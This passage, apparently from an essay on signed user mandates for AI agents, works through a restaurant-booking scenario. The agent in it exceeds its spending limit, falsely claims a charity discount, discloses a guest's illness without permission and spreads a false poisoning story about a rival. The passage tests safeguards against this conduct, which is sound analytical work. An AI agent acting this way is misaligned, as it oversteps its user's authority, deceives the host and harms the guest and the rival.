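The mandate deals well with only the first of the four things the AI agent said. Payment software could refuse to send the €500, and a host who had seen the limit couldn't reasonably believe that the user had agreed to a €2,000 minimum. But a signature doesn't stop the agent from saying "€2,000 is fine." The host has to see the mandate before she relies on that answer, so during a phone call the agent must send it to her by text or through the restaurant's booking system. A small restaurant with only a landline and a paper diary can't check it.

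The mandate couldn't prevent the charity claim, but a host who compared the words "private birthday dinner" with what she had just heard would see that something was wrong. A restaurant that gives charities a discount would do better to ask for proof than to rely on an AI agent's claim. A charity regulator could issue a signed certificate of registration for this purpose.

The mandate comes too late to keep the guest's illness private, because the host already knows the diagnosis by the time she reads that the AI agent had no permission to reveal it. Keeping the information from the agent would protect the guest much better.

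The poisoning story doesn't fit anywhere in the table. The user could add "say nothing false or damaging about anyone", but the restaurant's software can't test a spoken sentence against that rule, and the rival isn't there to object. The provider could have a second program check each sentence before the agent says it. That might well work better than a signature, but it would be the provider's safeguard, independent of the user's mandate. If the rival later sued, the mandate would at least be good evidence that the user had asked only for a dinner.
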